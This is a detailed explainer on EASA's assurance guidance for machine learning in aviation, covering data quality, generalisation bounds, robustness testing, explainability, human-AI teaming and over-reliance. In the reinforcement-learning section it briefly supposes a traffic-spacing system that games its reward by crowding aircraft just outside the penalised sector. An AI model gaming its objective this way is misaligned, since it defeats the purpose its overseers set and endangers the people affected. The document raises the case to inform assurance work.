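Engineers can check whether data are representative by comparing each parameter's distribution with its expected distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the sun is less than 20 degrees above the horizon in 40 per cent of 10,000 images, but in only 25 per cent of expected landings, the gap is at least 0.15. Chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.014 only one time in twenty, so the images are clearly unrepresentative.

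EASA warns that such tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It suggests also building a discriminator, a function that estimates how likely it is that a data set comes from the expected distribution. Engineers can check the discriminator by giving it unlabelled data from inside and outside that distribution.

Completeness and representativeness can also conflict, as Galibert and colleagues note. If one landing in 500 takes place on a wet runway at dusk, a representative set of 100,000 landing images contains only 200 taken in those conditions, which may be too few to learn from. Developers can add more, but the average error on the enlarged set then no longer estimates the average error in service unless they weight the results back to the true proportions.

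The MLEAP experiments with these methods gave useful but imprecise results. The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but none of the methods could isolate even some of them. Experts still had to interpret every result. The methods worked reasonably well for systems that sort inputs into classes, but tests on numerical representations of speech produced nothing helpful. The underlying problem is that objective measurement requires knowing the full range and distribution of conditions in service, and developers use data because they do not know this.

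Under DM-06, the applicant divides the data into three sets. Developers fit the weights on the training set, compare versions of the model on the validation set, and keep the test set for verification. For safety-related applications, the test set should share no data points with the other two, although EASA may accept some overlap at low criticality. Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture even though they are separate data points, so it is safer to keep all the frames from a given flight, or a given airport, in the same set.

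EASA prefers real data for the test set, with synthetic data for cases such as flight beyond normal limits. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower physical simulations. Their test data can come entirely from the simulation, but the applicant must establish the simulation's accuracy (SU-01) and deal with the uncertainty that the approximation adds (SU-02).

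### Training the model and testing it

Before training starts, the applicant describes the model's architecture (LM-01) and sets its training requirements, including the performance expected on each data set (LM-02). Setting the expected performance in advance makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. The applicant must also confirm that the system cannot keep learning in service.

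Developers record how the error falls during training (LM-05) and assess any later simplification of the model, such as removing connections (LM-06). They also have to justify the model's complexity (LM-07). A model that is too simple makes the same mistakes whatever data it learns from (bias), and one that is too flexible changes noticeably with each new sample of training data (variance).

Once training is finished, the applicant measures the model's performance on the test set (LM-09) and tests its behaviour against each requirement that applies to the model (LM-10). If the results are poor and the developers retrain the model, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

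The next objectives cover stability, EASA's term for behaviour under ordinary variation, and robustness, its term for behaviour under adverse conditions. ISO standards generally use "robustness" for both. Developers can check the stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11) by retraining the network with some images replaced, or with different random starting weights, and seeing how much the result changes. They can check the stability of the trained model (LM-12) by adding realistic camera noise throughout the ODD and measuring how far, in pixels, the predicted corners move. Robustness tests (LM-13) use snow, fog, inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial inputs, which are images that someone has altered to cause an error.

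All such tests only sample the possible inputs, whereas formal methods use mathematical proof to cover many inputs at once. For example, a tool might prove that changing any pixels of one 100-by-100 image by up to two brightness levels never moves a predicted corner by more than three pixels. That proof would cover about 10⁶⁹⁹⁰ images, but they are all near copies of one photograph, and each new photograph would need its own proof.

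Most such proofs are local, as both EASA and the MLEAP team found. Collision avoidance is an exception because its networks take a handful of numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, instead of thousands of pixels. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers used Reluplex, the first tool of its type designed for deep neural networks, to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks.

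The same paper argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can show that a model behaves correctly for every input. This argument is convincing for stability throughout the ODD, but less so for generalisation, where EASA asks only for a statement of probability. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining methods. They rate statistical methods as suitable for measuring bias, variance and stability, and formal methods as suitable for stability and for showing which states a system can reach. They consider field trials and expert judgement practical but less reliable, though perhaps sufficient where little is at stake. Numalis has a commercial interest in formal methods, but the team acknowledges that these methods have difficulty with large models and that most of the tools are immature.

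### Bounding the error on new data

Under LM-04, the applicant must "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". The aim is to limit the difference between the error during development, E_in, and the error to expect in operation, E_out:

G = |E_out − E_in|

Since the data are a random sample, nobody can guarantee a limit on G outright. The applicant instead chooses a tolerance ε for the gap and a small probability δ of being wrong, and shows that

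P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

The classical way to find ε depends on how flexible the model is. Statisticians measure this with the VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a family of models can sort into two classes in every possible way. A more flexible family can fit the training data by memorising it, so a low training error is weaker evidence. With n training examples, the bound that EASA quotes is

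G < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

With a million examples and δ = 0.01, this gives a gap of up to 23 percentage points for a small model with d = 10,000. A neural network can easily have d = 1,000,000, which raises the limit to a useless 83 points. Reducing that limit to one point would take about 120 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data.

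MLEAP found much the same with a wider selection of bounds. Some were precise for moderate-sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. Galibert and colleagues also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a model that looks better by such a measure may do worse on new data.

The alternative is to ignore the model's complexity and use a separate test set. EASA mentions this option without prescribing a formula, but a result known as Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. If the model is fixed and the n test samples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ

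true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For 100,000 images and δ = 0.01, the added term is √(4.605 / 200,000) = 0.0048, or about half a percentage point. If the network misplaces the runway in 0.2 per cent of the test images, the applicant can therefore claim with 99 per cent confidence that the true error is below 0.7 per cent. The added term does not depend on the number of weights, but halving it takes four times as many images.

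If a network makes no errors on n independent samples, the sharper 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. For a true error rate p, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the limit. To show an error rate below one in a billion, an applicant would need about three billion independent samples without an error. One error would raise the limit to about 4.7/n and the requirement to about 4.7 billion samples.

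These calculations depend on assumptions that are easy to break:

- The model must be fixed before anyone sees its test results. If developers test 1,000 models on the same 100,000 images and keep the best, the margin grows from 0.48 to 0.76 points, even if they chose all 1,000 in advance.
- The samples must be independent. A thousand frames from one landing may contain little more information than a few.
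- The test images must come from the same distribution as the images in service. Suppose a network is perfect on dry runways and wrong on half of all wet ones. If 1 per cent of the test images are wet, its error is 0.5 per cent, but at an airport where 30 per cent of landings are wet, it will be 15 per cent.
- The labels must be correct.

The third assumption explains why EASA treats completeness and representativeness as prerequisites for a generalisation bound. A large test set reduces random error, but it does not correct for data sampled from the wrong conditions.

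Under LM-14, the applicant checks the bound against the test set. This is a real check if the bound came from theory or from the training data, but it adds little if the bound came from the test set, because the same images are then used to both derive and confirm it.

In unsupervised learning, developers label only the test data, and meeting LM-04 may be even harder. EASA gives this as one reason for accepting such models only at lower criticality for now.

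### From errors per image to failures per flight hour

The applicant still has to convert the figure from LM-04 into failures per flight hour. An approach from three nautical miles at 135 knots takes 80 seconds, so a camera taking ten images a second produces 800. If a network has made no errors on a million test images, the share of approaches with at least one error is below 800 × 3/1,000,000, or about one in 400.

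Whether a wrong result from the network matters depends on the rest of the system. Ordinary software after the network could ignore a single wrong result, so perhaps the guidance becomes dangerous only after 20 in a row. If the network gets one image in a thousand wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of 20 in a row is 10⁻⁶⁰. But if the errors all come from one unusual runway surface, the network might get every image of that approach wrong, and one approach in a thousand would be dangerous. The error rate on a test set of separate images would be the same in both cases.

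An applicant therefore also needs to know how errors cluster, how often the aircraft makes such approaches, and how many errors other equipment would catch. Under LM-09, the test results go to the safety assessment, where engineers can combine these figures. Galibert and colleagues similarly note that an accuracy of 95 per cent means little until somebody has looked at how the other 5 per cent of cases are distributed.

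### Putting the model on the aircraft

Implementation starts with freezing the model. Developers turn the weights into constants, remove everything needed only for training, and convert the result into a format that the target hardware can run. They may also reduce the model's numerical precision. In a format that stores numbers in steps of 1/128, for example, a weight of 0.0173 might become 0.0156. One such change is probably harmless, but millions together could affect the output.

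Under IMP-04, the applicant must identify each conversion and confirm that it does not affect behaviour beyond the agreed tolerance. A change that does affect behaviour should be made in the earlier training step, so that the developers verify the altered model in full. From then on, the inference model is largely ordinary software or hardware, and IMP-05 refers to the usual standards. These do not yet cover graphics processors well. These chips run neural networks efficiently, but the timing of their calculations can be hard to predict, and EASA says they will need specific guidance.

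The applicant then repeats much of the earlier verification. IMP-06 covers whether the model has kept its important properties, and IMP-07 covers differences between the training computer and the platform used for verification. For IMP-08 to IMP-10, the applicant measures performance, stability and robustness again. For IMP-11, the applicant tests the constituent against its requirements, first on the target hardware and then in its subsystem, with representative connections to equipment such as the camera.

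EASA adds what it calls "verification of verification" at the end. For DM-08, the applicant checks again that the ODD was right and that the test data cover all of it. For LM-16 and IMP-12, the applicant confirms that the test procedures were correct, that every discrepancy has been explained, and that the performance evaluation covers all pairs of ODD parameters. This resembles coverage analysis for conventional software, with combinations of conditions in place of lines of code. It is weaker because the network may still treat two similar images differently.

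Quality assurance (QA-01) applies throughout, with the degree of independence the project requires. Configuration management (CM-01) also applies throughout, and the developers keep the model, the data sets and the tools that processed the data under version control.

### Reusing models and buying them

An approved model may later be used at another airport or on another processor. EASA lets the applicant reuse any evidence that the change does not affect, but the final checks apply in every case. For a new airport, the developers revise the ODD, collect and label images, and re-establish the generalisation bound. For a new processor, they can keep the data and training evidence but must repeat the implementation work.

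Models trained by someone else are harder to assure. Under RU-01, the applicant assesses whether the model's purpose, ODD, performance and documentation suit the new use. Under RU-02, the applicant analyses the model's functions, and under RU-03 deactivates those the system does not need. The applicant must still assemble a test set and, for most bought models, measure performance and robustness. For several training objectives, including LM-04, the applicant can rely on the supplier's documentation, but the objectives apply in full if that documentation is insufficient.

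A large language model fits these rules badly. Its supplier may not disclose the training data, so the applicant may be unable to show that the data excluded the test questions. Unused functions are also difficult to deactivate, because the model uses the same weights to summarise a weather report as to write a poem. An applicant can filter the inputs and outputs but cannot easily remove the unused functions themselves.

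According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 allows off-the-shelf models, including language models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. The proposal covers only AI built for specific tasks. Because applicants have little access to the training process of an off-the-shelf model, most of the evidence would have to come from their own tests, and the operational design domain (ODD) would have to define acceptable language as well as weather and distance.

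### Reinforcement learning and knowledge-based systems

Issue 02 leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Proposed Issue 03 adds it, along with symbolic AI. In the trade press, Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, more narrowly, as covering data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning.

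According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the assurance process in Proposed Issue 03 covers scenarios and knowledge as well as data. This matters for reinforcement learning, which has no labelled data set to inspect. For example, a system that learns to space arriving aircraft would create its own data by making decisions in a simulator. Developers would need to show that the simulated traffic is complete and representative, and that the simulator behaves like real airspace.

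They could still use Hoeffding's inequality once the model is frozen, by counting each independent simulated session as one sample. With 100,000 sessions the margin would again be half a percentage point, but only for traffic like the simulator's. They would also need to check the reward. If the penalty for aircraft flying too close together applies only inside the controller's sector, the system might learn to crowd aircraft just outside the sector.

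Symbolic AI, which EASA also calls logic- and knowledge-based AI, draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. A maintenance system might hold the rule that high vibration and rising oil temperature suggest a worn bearing. Engineers can read and trace each rule, which they cannot do with a trained model's weights. But a reasoning engine combines the rules and can reach conclusions that nobody wrote down. Only 40 yes-or-no conditions produce about a trillion possible situations, so testing them all is impractical.

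EASA addresses this with a parallel method, which *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls LKB assurance. It focuses on whether the knowledge is correct, complete and representative. For the maintenance system, an assessor would look for rules that contradict each other and for faults that no rule covers. Some of this is easier than checking a neural network, because the assessor can discuss a doubtful rule with a mechanic.

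The draft also provides for "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal work to gather real-world data. This could help most where simulators or suppliers' documents leave doubts, since developers could compare the system's outputs with what pilots and controllers actually did. It would not remove the sample-size problem for rare failures. Research on the newer techniques is continuing. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA's AI conference in September 2026 included sessions on large language models and reinforcement learning.

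## Explanations and human factors requirements at each level

Learning assurance produces evidence for engineers and authorities to study before a system enters service, but that evidence does little to help a pilot who has seconds to decide whether to trust a runway outline on the display. In Issue 02, EASA therefore asks applicants for two kinds of explanation, each for different people.

| | Development explainability | Operational explainability |
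|---|---|---|
| Audience | Engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators | End users, such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers |
| Purpose | To strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, find remaining bias and look for unintended behaviour | To let the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| Detail | Deep, covering the whole model or a single output | As much as the user needs and can absorb in the situation |
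| Timing | During development and after operation | Before, during or after a decision, with some knowledge from training |
| AI levels | All | 1B to 3A |

### Explanations for engineers and investigators

One development method EASA mentions is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced a particular result. Engineers have some reassurance if those pixels lie along the edges of the runway, but if they lie on a hangar next to it, the network may have learned to recognise one airport. Other methods examine the model as a whole, for example by finding the images that one part of the network responds to most strongly. EASA calls these methods illustrative because research is continuing and they mostly suit networks that process images.

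EASA considers explanations impractical without learning assurance. A clear explanation of how a model reached its answer is of little use if nobody has shown that its answers are usually right.

Under EXP-09, the applicant must also provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. Airlines can use the records to monitor how crews work with the system, and developers can use them to detect when conditions in service drift from the operational design domain (ODD). Accident investigators need enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see when communication between the user and the system broke down. This may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation.

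### What to explain, in how much detail and when

The applicant first decides which outputs need an explanation for the user's task (EXP-10). Each explanation must be clear (EXP-11) and enable the user to judge the decision or action (EXP-12). EASA suggests including the goal behind a recommendation, the circumstances the system took into account, the weight of each factor, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the source of the data.

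Suppose a passenger falls ill and a Level 1B tool recommends an airport 20 minutes further away than the nearest one. If the tool displays "Nearest runway closed, notice issued 14:10", the pilots have a reason, a source and a time, and can confirm the closure by radio, whereas "Best option, 94 per cent" would give them nothing to check.

EASA wants the amount of detail in an explanation to depend on the user's expertise, the urgency of the situation and the user's general trust in the system (EXP-13). Experts and people under time pressure usually need less. Trust is a more doubtful criterion. EASA says users who trust the system might accept less detail, while those with little trust might ask for more. A design that followed this pattern would give the least information to the people most likely to accept a wrong output. Where the system can be customised, users should also be able to set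 the level of detail themselves (EXP-14), which could have the same effect.

The applicant must define when explanations are available (EXP-15) and let users request more (EXP-16). Some explanation happens in training, since a pilot who has learned how a system works can often interpret its behaviour without help. EASA calls this latent explainability. During operation, the crew should receive information before an action that affects the flight. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because the extra drag changes the aircraft's performance. In an urgent situation, a full explanation may have to wait until afterwards.

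The runway detector shows how much timing matters. An aeroplane approaching at 135 knots on a normal three-degree slope descends about 12 feet every second. If the detector's output becomes unreliable at 300 feet and the pilots must decide by 200 feet whether to land, they have about eight seconds. A tone and the words "runway position unreliable" take about two of those seconds, which leaves the pilots over six seconds to respond.

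Suppose a synthetic voice says instead that low sun on a wet surface has reduced the contrast along the left edge, that few training images showed such conditions, and that the estimated error has grown. At an ordinary speaking rate, this 40-word explanation would take 16 seconds, while the aeroplane descended another 190 feet to about 110 feet. The same explanation would be useful in the briefing before the descent, when the crew could plan for a low sun.

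Even a clear, brief explanation can be wrong. A diversion tool might give the weather as the reason for its recommendation when its network relied mostly on something else. EXP-17 requires applicants to ensure that explanations are valid, but Issue 02 suggests no method for doing so. Applicants could test an explanation by changing the factor it names and checking whether the recommendation changes.

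### Warning the user about unreliable outputs

EXP-04 requires the system to be able to indicate how much confidence its output deserves. This indication helps only if it is calibrated, so that about 95 of every 100 outputs marked "95 per cent" are correct. EASA mentions calibration in its guidance on surrogate models but not in EXP-04.

The system must also monitor whether its inputs are inside the ODD, in both range and distribution (EXP-05). If the ODD allows three pixels of blur, a range check will catch an image with four. A distribution check can catch unusual combinations of permitted values, such as rain, a low sun and a long distance in one image, when the training data rarely combined them. Further monitors check the performance of the outputs (EXP-06) and their confidence (EXP-07).

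Users must learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct the situation (EXP-19), and their training must include procedures for handling the monitors' outputs (EXP-18). For the runway detector, the procedure might be to go around unless the pilots can see the runway.

The usefulness of such warnings depends heavily on how rare the problem is. Suppose the detector is unreliable on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these but gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of good approaches. In 100,000 approaches, the monitor would give 90 correct warnings and 999 false alarms. Only about one warning in 12 would be correct, and pilots might soon stop acting on the warnings. Issue 02 sets no limit on false alarms, so applicants and authorities would have to agree on one.

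### What each level adds

EASA expects explanations and human factors work to increase with the AI level, roughly as follows.

| AI level | Example | Change for the user | Explanation | Human factors guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | A display that detects nearby traffic | None compared with existing systems | Nothing new | Existing rules for interfaces |
| 1B | A tool that recommends an airport for a diversion | Medium: the user needs to understand an output in order to act on it | Support for the user's own decision | New design principles for operational explainability |
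| 2A | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Medium: the system acts and gives feedback on its decisions and actions | Enough to let the user cooperate with the system | Existing rules adapted, with new criteria for interaction and for dividing tasks |
| 2B | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | High: the user and the system communicate and adjust plans together | Enough to let the user discuss and negotiate a plan | As for 2A, with objectives for collaboration |

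Existing human factors rules are much stronger for cockpits than for air traffic control. For large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302 requires manufacturers to design the flight deck so that crews make fewer errors and can manage those they do make. EASA considers this a valid starting point for AI. The European regulation on air traffic management has no equivalent for the design of equipment. Providers must assess how a change affects the way people contribute to safety, but EASA found no comprehensive human factors requirements to which it could add new ones for AI. It refers applicants to assessment methods from SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, and Eurocontrol, the European organisation for air traffic management.

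### Sharing a picture of the situation

Most of the teaming objectives, HF-01 to HF-09, concern collaboration at Level 2B. The system needs to build a representation of the situation from current data on the aircraft, its surroundings and the user. It should use this representation to give the user only the information relevant to the phase of flight and the current task.

Under HF-03, applicants should ensure that the shared picture reflects the user's own, and the user can ask for changes to the system's version. This could cause trouble when the user is mistaken. If a pilot has lined up with the wrong parallel runway and tells the system it is the correct one, a system that automatically changed its picture to match would remove the only disagreement that might have alerted the pilot. A safer design would record what the pilot said but keep showing the conflicting position data. EASA asks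 applicants to check for mismatches between the user's picture and the system's in trials with users.

### Negotiating and dividing tasks

Pilots and controllers often check each other's decisions before acting. HF-04 extends this practice to an AI-based system's decisions when the operator's procedures require validation. At Level 2A, the system must give feedback early enough for the user to double-check or veto a decision.

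HF-05 covers complex situations in normal operations. A busy controller may settle on one solution and stop looking for others. The system should then be able to identify a better plan, present its consequences, such as time, workload and distance flown, and make its reasons available. The controller can reject the plan, and the system must act on the rejection.

When something has failed, HF-06 requires the system to diagnose the problem, find its cause, propose a solution and set out the consequences. In EASA's example, a system that issues clearances to aircraft by voice should detect that a transmitter has failed and that no aircraft is receiving its messages. If the solution is to switch the system off, the controller also needs to know which information will be lost.

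HF-07 is harder to meet. The system should detect a user's poor decisions in a time-critical situation, then alert and help the user early enough for them to act. EASA suggests detecting urgency from the phase of flight, how fast the user is working the controls, or stress in the user's voice. An alert takes attention from a user who may have none to spare, and a wrong alert could lead the user to replace a good decision with a worse one. An applicant would need evidence of how often each happens.

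Under HF-09, the user and the system must be able to change who does what during operation. A pilot might hand over radio communication for the rest of the flight, or ask for a single check while busy on the radio. The user needs to be aware of each change and the system needs to register it, because otherwise a task could be missed when each leaves it to the other.

### Speech and gestures

EASA expects some Level 2 systems to use spoken language. Ordinary speech needs no special commands, but it leaves room for error. EASA distinguishes misunderstanding, where the listener fails to recover the literal message, from misinterpretation, where the listener fills in missing parts in a way the speaker did not intend. For example, "Take us down to five" might mean 5,000 feet or flight level 50, which can differ by hundreds of feet.

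The system should acknowledge what the user wants, detect signs of confusion in the user's replies or actions, and resolve it by repeating, rephrasing or asking (HF-10 to HF-13). It should keep quiet while the user is talking to someone else, except in an emergency (HF-14). Users must be told about the system's limits (HF-15), because fluent speech can make them too confident in its other abilities.

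A restricted vocabulary with fixed grammar, like that of air traffic radio, reduces ambiguity but gives the user more to remember. HF-23 requires a system that uses spoken language to be able to switch between this style and natural speech according to how well the dialogue is going. A pilot must also be able to turn natural speech off and still receive the information through a screen, another kind of sound or touch (HF-21).

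Gestures should match their meaning, such as pointing up for a climb and down for a descent (HF-17). The system must ignore unintended movements (HF-18) and acknowledge deliberate commands (HF-20). EASA advises against requiring gestures when the user's hands are busy, as they often are in a cockpit. The system should also adapt how it communicates to the user's workload, fatigue or preferences (HF-25).

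### Errors and failures

EASA expects AI to change the mistakes people make. Users may accept a plausible but wrong output without examining it. EASA calls this an error of commission and expects it to become more likely from Level 1B to 2A and again from 2A to 2B. Users may also skip a task because they believe the system is doing it. More requests for confirmation create more chances to press the wrong button, and CS 25.1302 largely does not cover such slips because it assumes a skilled pilot.

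Applicants must design against errors caused by a poor interface (HF-26) or by poor coordination between the user and the system (HF-27). For the second kind, EASA coins the term human-AI resource management, by analogy with crew resource management. Since some errors will still happen, the system must tolerate them (HF-28), give users a chance to detect them (HF-29) and inform users when it detects one (HF-30). For example, the system could read back a new altitude and wait for confirmation before acting.

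When the system itself fails, it should diagnose the failure (HF-31), propose a solution (HF-32) and help carry it out (HF-33). It can do this only if the part that does the diagnosis still works. A power failure could disable both the function and its explanation, so the user also needs a way to continue without either. EASA lists backup systems and manual processes among the possible workarounds.

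### Testing whether explanations improve oversight

EASA justifies operational explainability by arguing that users understand less of the logic behind decisions as a system takes over more of them, and that explanations restore enough understanding for user and system to work together efficiently. This is plausible, but efficient cooperation is different from effective oversight, which requires users to reject wrong outputs as well as accept right ones.

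Suppose a tool gives controllers 1,000 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong. Without explanations, they accept 90 per cent of the right suggestions and half of the wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, they accept 98 per cent of the right ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. Total acceptance rises from 892 to about 974, but the wrong suggestions accepted also rise from 10 to 14. Researchers who measured only acceptance would count this as a success.

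The European research project MAHALO studied explanations with air traffic controllers. Its researchers built a machine-learning system that detects when aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other and suggests how to resolve these conflicts. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes two field studies of the system in two EU countries, with 35 operational controllers in total. The researchers first recorded how the controllers resolved conflicts, then trained the system on this behaviour.

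In the main experiment, the researchers varied the source of the suggestions and the display for each controller, which let them compare each person's responses under different settings. The suggestions came from a model of the controller's own style, a model of the group's average style or an optimised model. The display showed a basic set of vectors, an enhanced diagram, or the diagram with further information. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the researchers measured acceptance, agreement, workload and general opinions, among other things.

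*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* presents the project team's reasoning in a grid that classifies systems by what they do and whether the controller understands why. A system that behaves strangely is "stupid" if there is no apparent reason and "peculiar" if the behaviour makes sense to the controller. A system that does the right thing is "confusing" if the reason is unclear and "perfect" if the controller understands it.

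The grid treats a suggestion that matches the controller's style as "the right thing". This is reasonable for studying acceptance but risky for oversight, because a model trained on a controller's own decisions may repeat that controller's mistakes, and the controller will probably find them convincing. Treating a style match as correct also fits poorly with HF-05 and HF-07, which require the system to disagree when the user has chosen badly.

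Sample size is another limit. Even if all 35 controllers in an experiment caught a planted error, the share of controllers in general who would miss it could be as high as 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Experiments of this size can compare displays, but they cannot show that oversight failures are rare.

An earlier project, MUFASA, found that controllers accepted a decision aid more, and performed better with it, when its suggestions matched their own way of solving conflicts. But controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions when they mistakenly believed that automation had produced them. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying...*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn used real-time simulations with 14 controllers to test three possible causes separately: bias against advice from automation, inconsistency in how a controller solves the same problem twice, and the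 way the interface presented the solution.

How much an explanation can help depends on the cause. Better presentation might help a controller who misread the display. It would help much less if the controller distrusted anything from a machine, since the controller had already worked out the solution in question. EASA makes a related point in Issue 02, describing explainability as only one of several influences on trust, along with experience, training, predictability and the reliability of the system.

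These experiments support tailoring explanations to the people who will use them. They are weaker evidence that explanations make oversight effective, because they mainly concern whether controllers accept advice. A direct test would insert wrong outputs into realistic work without warning and count how many users notice in time, with and without the explanation.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

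EASA comes close to requiring such a test. Under ET-02, the applicant should ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating overreliance". Reliance is acceptable, but it becomes over-reliance when the user can no longer oversee the system, so applicants must verify that users can still oversee it. However, testing cannot demonstrate "no risk", however many users take part, and the requirement conflicts with EASA's own expectation that errors of commission will become more likely at higher levels. An authority would probably have to decide how many missed errors it can accept.

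Too little reliance can also be dangerous, for example if a pilot ignores a correct warning after many false ones, and EASA acknowledges this risk of under-trust. The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations describe the aim as calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how reliable the system is. Their joint position paper (ECA & IFALPA, 2025) lists it among their priorities, together with explainable systems and training that preserves core piloting skills.

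Loss of skill is a slower problem. If a system resolves 95 of every 100 conflicts, the controller gets one-twentieth of the former practice, and the remaining five are likely to be the difficult ones. A person who rarely solves a problem also becomes worse at recognising a bad solution, which weakens oversight, and explanations don't replace the lost practice.

Under ET-08, applicants must assess the risk of de-skilling and reduce it through training, such as practice in a controlled environment followed by an evaluation. EASA expects stricter measures at Level 2B than at 2A. ET-07 covers the new skills users need, which they should learn through theory, practice and on-the-job mentoring. EASA does not say how often users should practise the old skills, and an evaluation at the end of a course cannot show how much of a skill they will retain six months later.

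### The 2025 survey of aviation professionals

EASA asked aviation professionals about these issues in a survey on the ethics of AI and announced the results in September 2025 (EASA, 2025). Berlenga (2025) analysed 231 valid responses in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*. Respondents had to work in aviation and either work with AI or be affected by it in their work. About 81 per cent were men, 78 per cent were senior professionals, and 76 per cent worked directly with AI-based systems. About 80 per cent worked in technical areas of the industry and 17 per cent worked for national aviation authorities.

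Respondents rated eight hypothetical cases from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance. The average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. Comfort averaged 4.58, acceptance 4.34 and trust 4.28. Of the respondents, 171 (74 per cent) rejected at least one case by giving it an acceptance score of 3 or less. EASA's summary gives this share as about two-thirds.

The case about de-skilling had the lowest overall rating, with a comfort score of 3.62. It described an AI-based system that takes over the respondent's role in air traffic control. Respondents were sure that without practice they would lose their skills and be unable to recover the situation by hand if the system failed. Working in a team with an AI-based system scored 4.71. This suggests that people object more to being replaced than to sharing work, although the cases also differed in other ways.

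Monitoring a pilot's physiological data to measure workload had the second-lowest rating, at 4.18, with trust at 3.86. Respondents mentioned invasion of privacy, threats to their careers and misuse of data. These concerns complicate the Level 2 objectives, because a system that adapts to fatigue or detects stress in a pilot's voice has to collect similar information.

Support for regulation was much clearer than opinion on the cases themselves. At least 80 per cent of respondents wanted rules in each of the six cases where Berlenga asked about them, and more than 90 per cent wanted them for teaming and physiological monitoring. In each of the six, more than half named EASA as the main oversight authority.

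The sample was not representative of the profession, because EASA distributed the survey through its AI community and digital channels, and people chose whether to answer. The survey closed in January 2024, two months before EASA published Issue 02, so the respondents were not judging the current guidance.

Respondents were asked who should be accountable when a person works in a team with an AI-based system. The organisation that deploys the system came first, at 39 per cent, and the end user came last, at 6 per cent. Berlenga concluded that Issue 03 of the concept paper should consider the topic further.

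## How the AI level and the assurance level combine

An applicant who knows the AI level and the assurance level can look up the evidence EASA expects in Chapter D of Issue 02. A table there lists the objectives and marks the AI levels and assurance levels at which each one applies. The AI level describes the whole AI-based system, while the assurance level describes the item that contains the trained model. If a taxiing aid used one network to find obstacles and another to read signs, the two networks would share an AI level but could have different assurance levels.

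### How to read EASA's table

The table has five columns for assurance levels because EASA has to line up the aircraft scale with two air traffic management scales. The last two columns below add the number of objectives EASA leaves to the applicant and the limits it has set for supervised learning.

| Column | Aircraft | Air traffic management | Objectives left to the applicant | Accepted at first |
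|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAL A | SWAL 1, AL 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | DAL B | AL 2 | 0 | No |
| 3 | DAL C | SWAL 2, AL 3 | 0 | Aircraft only |
| 4 | None | SWAL 3, AL 4 | About 25 | Yes |
| 5 | DAL D | SWAL 4, AL 5 | About 28 | Yes |

For each objective, a column contains one of two marks or is blank. One mark means that the applicant should satisfy the objective with independence, so that someone other than the author checks the work. The other means that the applicant should satisfy the objective but does not require independence. If the column is blank, the applicant may decide whether to satisfy the objective.

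A separate symbol shows which AI levels an objective applies to: all four levels from 1A to 2B, 1B and above, 2A and above, or 2B alone. An objective that applies at one level therefore still applies as the system gains authority.

In effect, each objective has two thresholds, and it applies only if the system reaches both. LM-04, which requires a generalisation bound, applies from the lowest AI level, but only at DAL C or higher. HF-09, on reassigning tasks during operation, starts at Level 2B and applies even at DAL D. A virtual co-pilot at Level 2B and DAL D would therefore need to be able to reassign tasks in flight but would not need a generalisation bound.

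Some domains add a third scale for information security, the security assurance level (SAL), which runs from 1 to 3, with 3 the most demanding. Applicants are expected to identify the security risks at all three levels, but at SAL 1 they seem free to negotiate with the authority how far they must document and test the countermeasures.

### Which objectives respond to which grading

The table has 130 entries, counting the labelling objective twice because it has separate versions for supervised and unsupervised learning. The effects of the AI level and the assurance level vary widely from one building block to another.

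| Building block | Entries | Left to the applicant at DAL D | Grading that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness analysis | 21 | 0 | Neither: every applicant does all of it |
| AI assurance | 63 | 25 | Assurance level |
| Human factors | 44 | 1 | AI level |
| Safety risk mitigation | 2 | 2 | Both affect how much is needed |

Within AI assurance, development explainability changes most at DAL D, where 8 of its 9 objectives become discretionary. So do 8 of the 16 objectives on learning, 5 of the 12 on implementation and 3 of the 9 entries on data. The applicant must still measure the model's performance, test it against its requirements, and check its stability and robustness, both before and after converting it for the aircraft. The discretionary objectives mostly concern evidence that the test results can be trusted: the generalisation bound, the stability of the learning algorithm,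 and confirmation that the data and tests were complete.

DO-178C requires developers of conventional software to account for a program's internal workings only at level C and above. EASA asks for the nearest equivalent for a trained model from the same level.

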